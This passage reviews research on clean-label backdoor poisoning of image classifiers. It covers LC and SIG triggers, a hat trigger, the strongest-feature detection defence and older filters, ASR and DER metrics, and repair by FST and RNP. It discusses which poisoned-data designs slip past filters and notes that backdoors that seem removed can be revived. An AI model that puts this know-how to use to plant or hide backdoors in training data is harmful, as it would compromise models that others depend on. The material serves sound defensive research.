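The perturbation matters more when the trigger is faint. Turner and colleagues show perturbed images with a pattern of strength 16 in all four corners and judge that they look benign and close to the originals. An unperturbed image with the same pattern would look even closer to the original, though the non-adversarial attack may not work with a trigger this faint.

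SIG has no visible patch, so Wu and colleagues class its trigger as invisible and LC's as visible. These labels describe the type of trigger and don't come from tests with human viewers. A SIG wave of strength 20 changes some pixel values by more than LC's perturbation usually does. Its stripes are probably easiest to see on smooth backgrounds, such as the sky behind an airplane.

The trigger can also be something that belongs in a photograph. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the labels. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. A reviewer has little reason to reject a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

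### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use the hats to argue that no defence can detect backdoors without some assumption that separates triggers from natural features. Some ordinary features already work like triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", although nobody has tampered with its training data.

Their assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a corner patch. To define its strength, let $g(k)$ be the average margin on images with the feature, for models trained on random subsets that contain exactly $k$ other images with it. The margin is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The strength is

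$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A feature can be measured by how much one more training image with it improves the model's answers on other images with it. If a trigger works, the model must do badly on triggered images when trained on no examples of the trigger and well when trained on all of them. The model's margin on triggered images must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

The defender doesn't know which images have the trigger, so they can't compute its strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues instead train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and estimate how much each training image $i$ raises or lowers the margin on every other image $z$. They call this effect $w_{z,i}$. For a group $\Phi$ of images that share a feature, the strength is approximately

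$$\underset{z \in \Phi}{\text{average}}\left[\;\underset{i \in \Phi}{\text{average}}\; w_{z,i} \;-\; \underset{i \notin \Phi}{\text{average}}\; w_{z,i}\right]$$

The formula's value is large when images in the group help the model classify one another much more than outside images do. Poisoned images should form such a group because they share the trigger.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the method starts from a random group and keeps swapping images in and out as long as this raises the total. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. Images that often end up in the final groups get a high score, and the defender deletes the 10% of the training set with the highest scores.

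### Does a weak trigger escape?

A weakly learned trigger could break the assumption. A plain target-class image already has a large margin because of its content, so another poisoned example may raise that margin only a little. Some natural feature might then be stronger than the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with two measurements. The first checked whether the trigger's estimated effect was larger on the images they knew were poisoned. The second used the scores a defender would get from the search. The table gives both as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one (50% for guessing).

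| Attack | Poison rate | Test of the assumption | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1.5% | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Perturbed | 5% | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| Non-adversarial | 5% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Non-adversarial | 10% | 98.3% | 95.5% |

At the shared rate of 5%, the plain images are about 2 points harder to detect. The assumption still holds well for them, even though the attack succeeded only 26% of the time. It only requires the trigger to be stronger than other features that occur in the same number of images, and few natural features shared by a few hundred images are likely to have much effect.

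The assumption failed for a dirty-label attack at a rate of 5% because the trigger was too easy to learn. Models trained on half the data had already learned it fully, so one more poisoned image changed nothing and the estimated strength was close to zero. The first measurement fell to 60.9%. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised it to 99.3%.

A much weaker plain attack might still escape detection. If it uses only 20 or 75 poisoned images, models trained on half of them may hardly respond to the trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test such an attack. They argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's trigger. This is less reassuring if at test time the attacker can strengthen a trigger that the model has only partly learned.

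The method also needs a lot of computation, since training the 100,000 models takes about a day on 16 graphics processors. Deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 removes 5,000 images, so if 250 are poisoned, at least 95% of the deleted images are clean. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 87% to between 83.8% and 84.9% in the four clean-label runs.

### What is left after filtering

Khaddaj and colleagues compared their method with four older defences. Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures look for outliers in a network's internal features. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help the model classify clean ones. The table shows the ASR of a new model trained after each defence.

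| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1.5% | 15.66% | 5.35% | 7.66% | 0.80% | 0.71% | 0.92% |
| Perturbed | 5% | 58.57% | 45.44% | 46.78% | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| Non-adversarial | 5% | 26.09% | 23.64% | 18.48% | 9.17% | 9.90% | 3.56% |
| Non-adversarial | 10% | 50.62% | 44.82% | 44.14% | 24.72% | 26.07% | 3.42% |

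Spectral Signatures and ISPL each cut the perturbed attack's success rate to below 1%, but at the same poison rate they left the plain attack's at 9% to 10%. Without a defence, the plain attack was less successful than the perturbed one.

ISPL's assumption may explain this. A plain poisoned image is still a good example of its class, so training on it helps the model recognise clean images. A perturbed image contains features of a wrong class and probably helps much less. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks, such as Turner and colleagues', can get past ISPL because their poisoned images help the model in this way. In their own tests, however, ISPL stopped the perturbed version.

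For Spectral Signatures, the plain images' internal features may be too similar to those of the rest of their class to stand out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two outlier methods left most of both attacks in place.

The strongest-feature method did best against the plain attack. The new models still assigned 3.4% to 3.6% of images with the trigger to the target class, but the backdoor may not be the cause, because adding the trigger lowered their accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The models probably misclassified most of those images the same way without the trigger.

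These results come from one model per setting, and the clean-label runs may not all have used the same trigger. The choice of trigger can matter a lot. In two dirty-label runs with different triggers, both at a rate of 1.5%, Spectral Signatures lowered the ASR from 88% to 74% in one and from 50% to 10% in the other.

### Removed, or weak from the start?

A low ASR after a defence can be misleading if the attack was weak before it. At a rate of 5%, Activation Clustering left the plain attack at 24% and the perturbed one at 45%, so it may seem to work better against the plain attack. But it lowered the plain attack's ASR by only 2.5 points, compared with 13 for the perturbed one. The share of the original success that a defence removes is more informative:

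$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, Activation Clustering removed 9% of the plain attack's success and 22% of the perturbed attack's. ISPL removed 62% and 99%, and the strongest-feature method removed 86% and 99%. Only SPECTRE removed more of the plain attack's success, with 29% compared with 20%. The measure still slightly understates how well a defence works against a weak attack, because ordinary mistakes make up more of the remaining ASR.

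Another solution is to compare attacks with similar initial ASRs. The plain attack had an ASR of 51% at a poisoning rate of 10%, not far below the perturbed attack's 59% at 5%. ISPL reduced the plain attack's ASR to 26% and the perturbed attack's to under 1%. The plain attack's lower starting point can't explain a difference this large, so its poisoned images were harder for ISPL to deal with. However, the plain attack used twice as many poisoned images, which may have helped it get past the filter.

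The opposite mistake is also possible. Wu and colleagues rate defences by a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a loss of clean accuracy. With $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ as the two drops, written as fractions, it is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that completely removes a backdoor without reducing accuracy scores 0.525 if the backdoor's ASR was 5%, and 0.995 if it was 99%.

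For Khaddaj and colleagues' figures at a 5% rate, the formula gives 0.60 for the strongest-feature method against the plain attack and 0.56 for Activation Clustering against the perturbed one. These scores are almost the same, although one attack had practically stopped working and the other still succeeded 45% of the time, so a defender needs to see the ASR before and after the defence.

### Poison rate and the choice of defence

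Wu and colleagues tested LC and SIG against 16 defences each, but they discuss the two attacks under different defences, so their analysis doesn't rank them. It does show that poisoning more images can help or hurt an attacker. This matters for plain attacks, which usually need more poisoned images.

Filters such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures tend to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them, so the ASR after filtering usually rises with the poison rate. In Khaddaj and colleagues' results, for example, the plain attack's ASR after filtering with Spectral Signatures was 9% at the lower poison rate and 25% at the higher one.

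Fine-tuning the finished model on a small set of clean images leaves an ASR that first rises with the poison rate and then falls sharply. For LC, fine-tuning changed the network's activations much more when the whole target class was poisoned than when half of it was. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model with the higher poison rate fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on them changes its weights more.

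A similar effect appeared for SIG under Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in the network. ANP removed 328 neurons when half of the class was poisoned and 466 when all of it was. After pruning, the poisoned images still formed a cluster in the network's internal features when half of the class was poisoned, but not when all of it was.

A model is easier to repair when a whole class is poisoned, but this is of little use to an attacker because such a model already fails on clean images of that class. The results with half the class poisoned are more relevant, and they show that both LC under fine-tuning and SIG under ANP were harder to remove.

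### Repairing a trained model

Song, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the repair of LC and SIG in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with airplane as the target class and poisoned 2,500 images, which is 5% of the training set and half of the airplane class. Before repair, the two attacks were about equally strong, both with an ASR above 98% and a clean accuracy of 94.7%.

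LC used a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255 and a fully visible pattern in all four corners. SIG used a wave of strength 40, twice what Barni and colleagues used on traffic signs.

The defender had 1,000 clean images and used one of two repair methods. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) continues training while pushing the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) makes the model unlearn clean images, then restores its accuracy, and uses this process to find and remove neurons linked to the backdoor.

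| Attack | Repair | ASR after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Largest loss in any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC | FST | 0.36% | −0.40 points | 2.03 points |
| LC | RNP | 9.25% | −2.05 points | 13.80 points |
| SIG | FST | 1.70% | −0.78 points | 2.77 points |
| SIG | RNP | 1.52% | −0.01 points | 1.47 points |

The ASRs are low partly because of how Song and colleagues chose which models to report. Each method produces several candidates, such as models after different amounts of training or pruning. They kept only those with an ASR of at most 10%, then picked the one with the highest clean accuracy. RNP may therefore be able to reduce LC's ASR below the reported 9.25%, but with lower clean accuracy.

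The cost of the repair is a better basis for comparison. With RNP, removing SIG cost almost no accuracy, while removing LC cost 2 points overall. For LC, the two worst-affected classes lost an average of 11.35 points, so together they account for a loss of

$$\frac{2 \times 11.35}{10} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

in overall accuracy, slightly more than the whole drop. The other eight classes therefore gained a little on balance. With FST the order is reversed, and LC was slightly cheaper to remove than SIG.

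So neither attack was consistently harder to remove. LC and SIG also use different triggers, so this comparison, like others of the two, doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation. The results also cover only one poison rate, which is high.

A low ASR after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which repaired models seemed safe but still contained a dormant backdoor. In one, the backdoor's effect returned quickly, and in the other, the researchers reactivated it. The 2026 study didn't test LC or SIG this way, so its results show that the usual trigger stopped working but don't rule out that an attacker could revive the backdoor.
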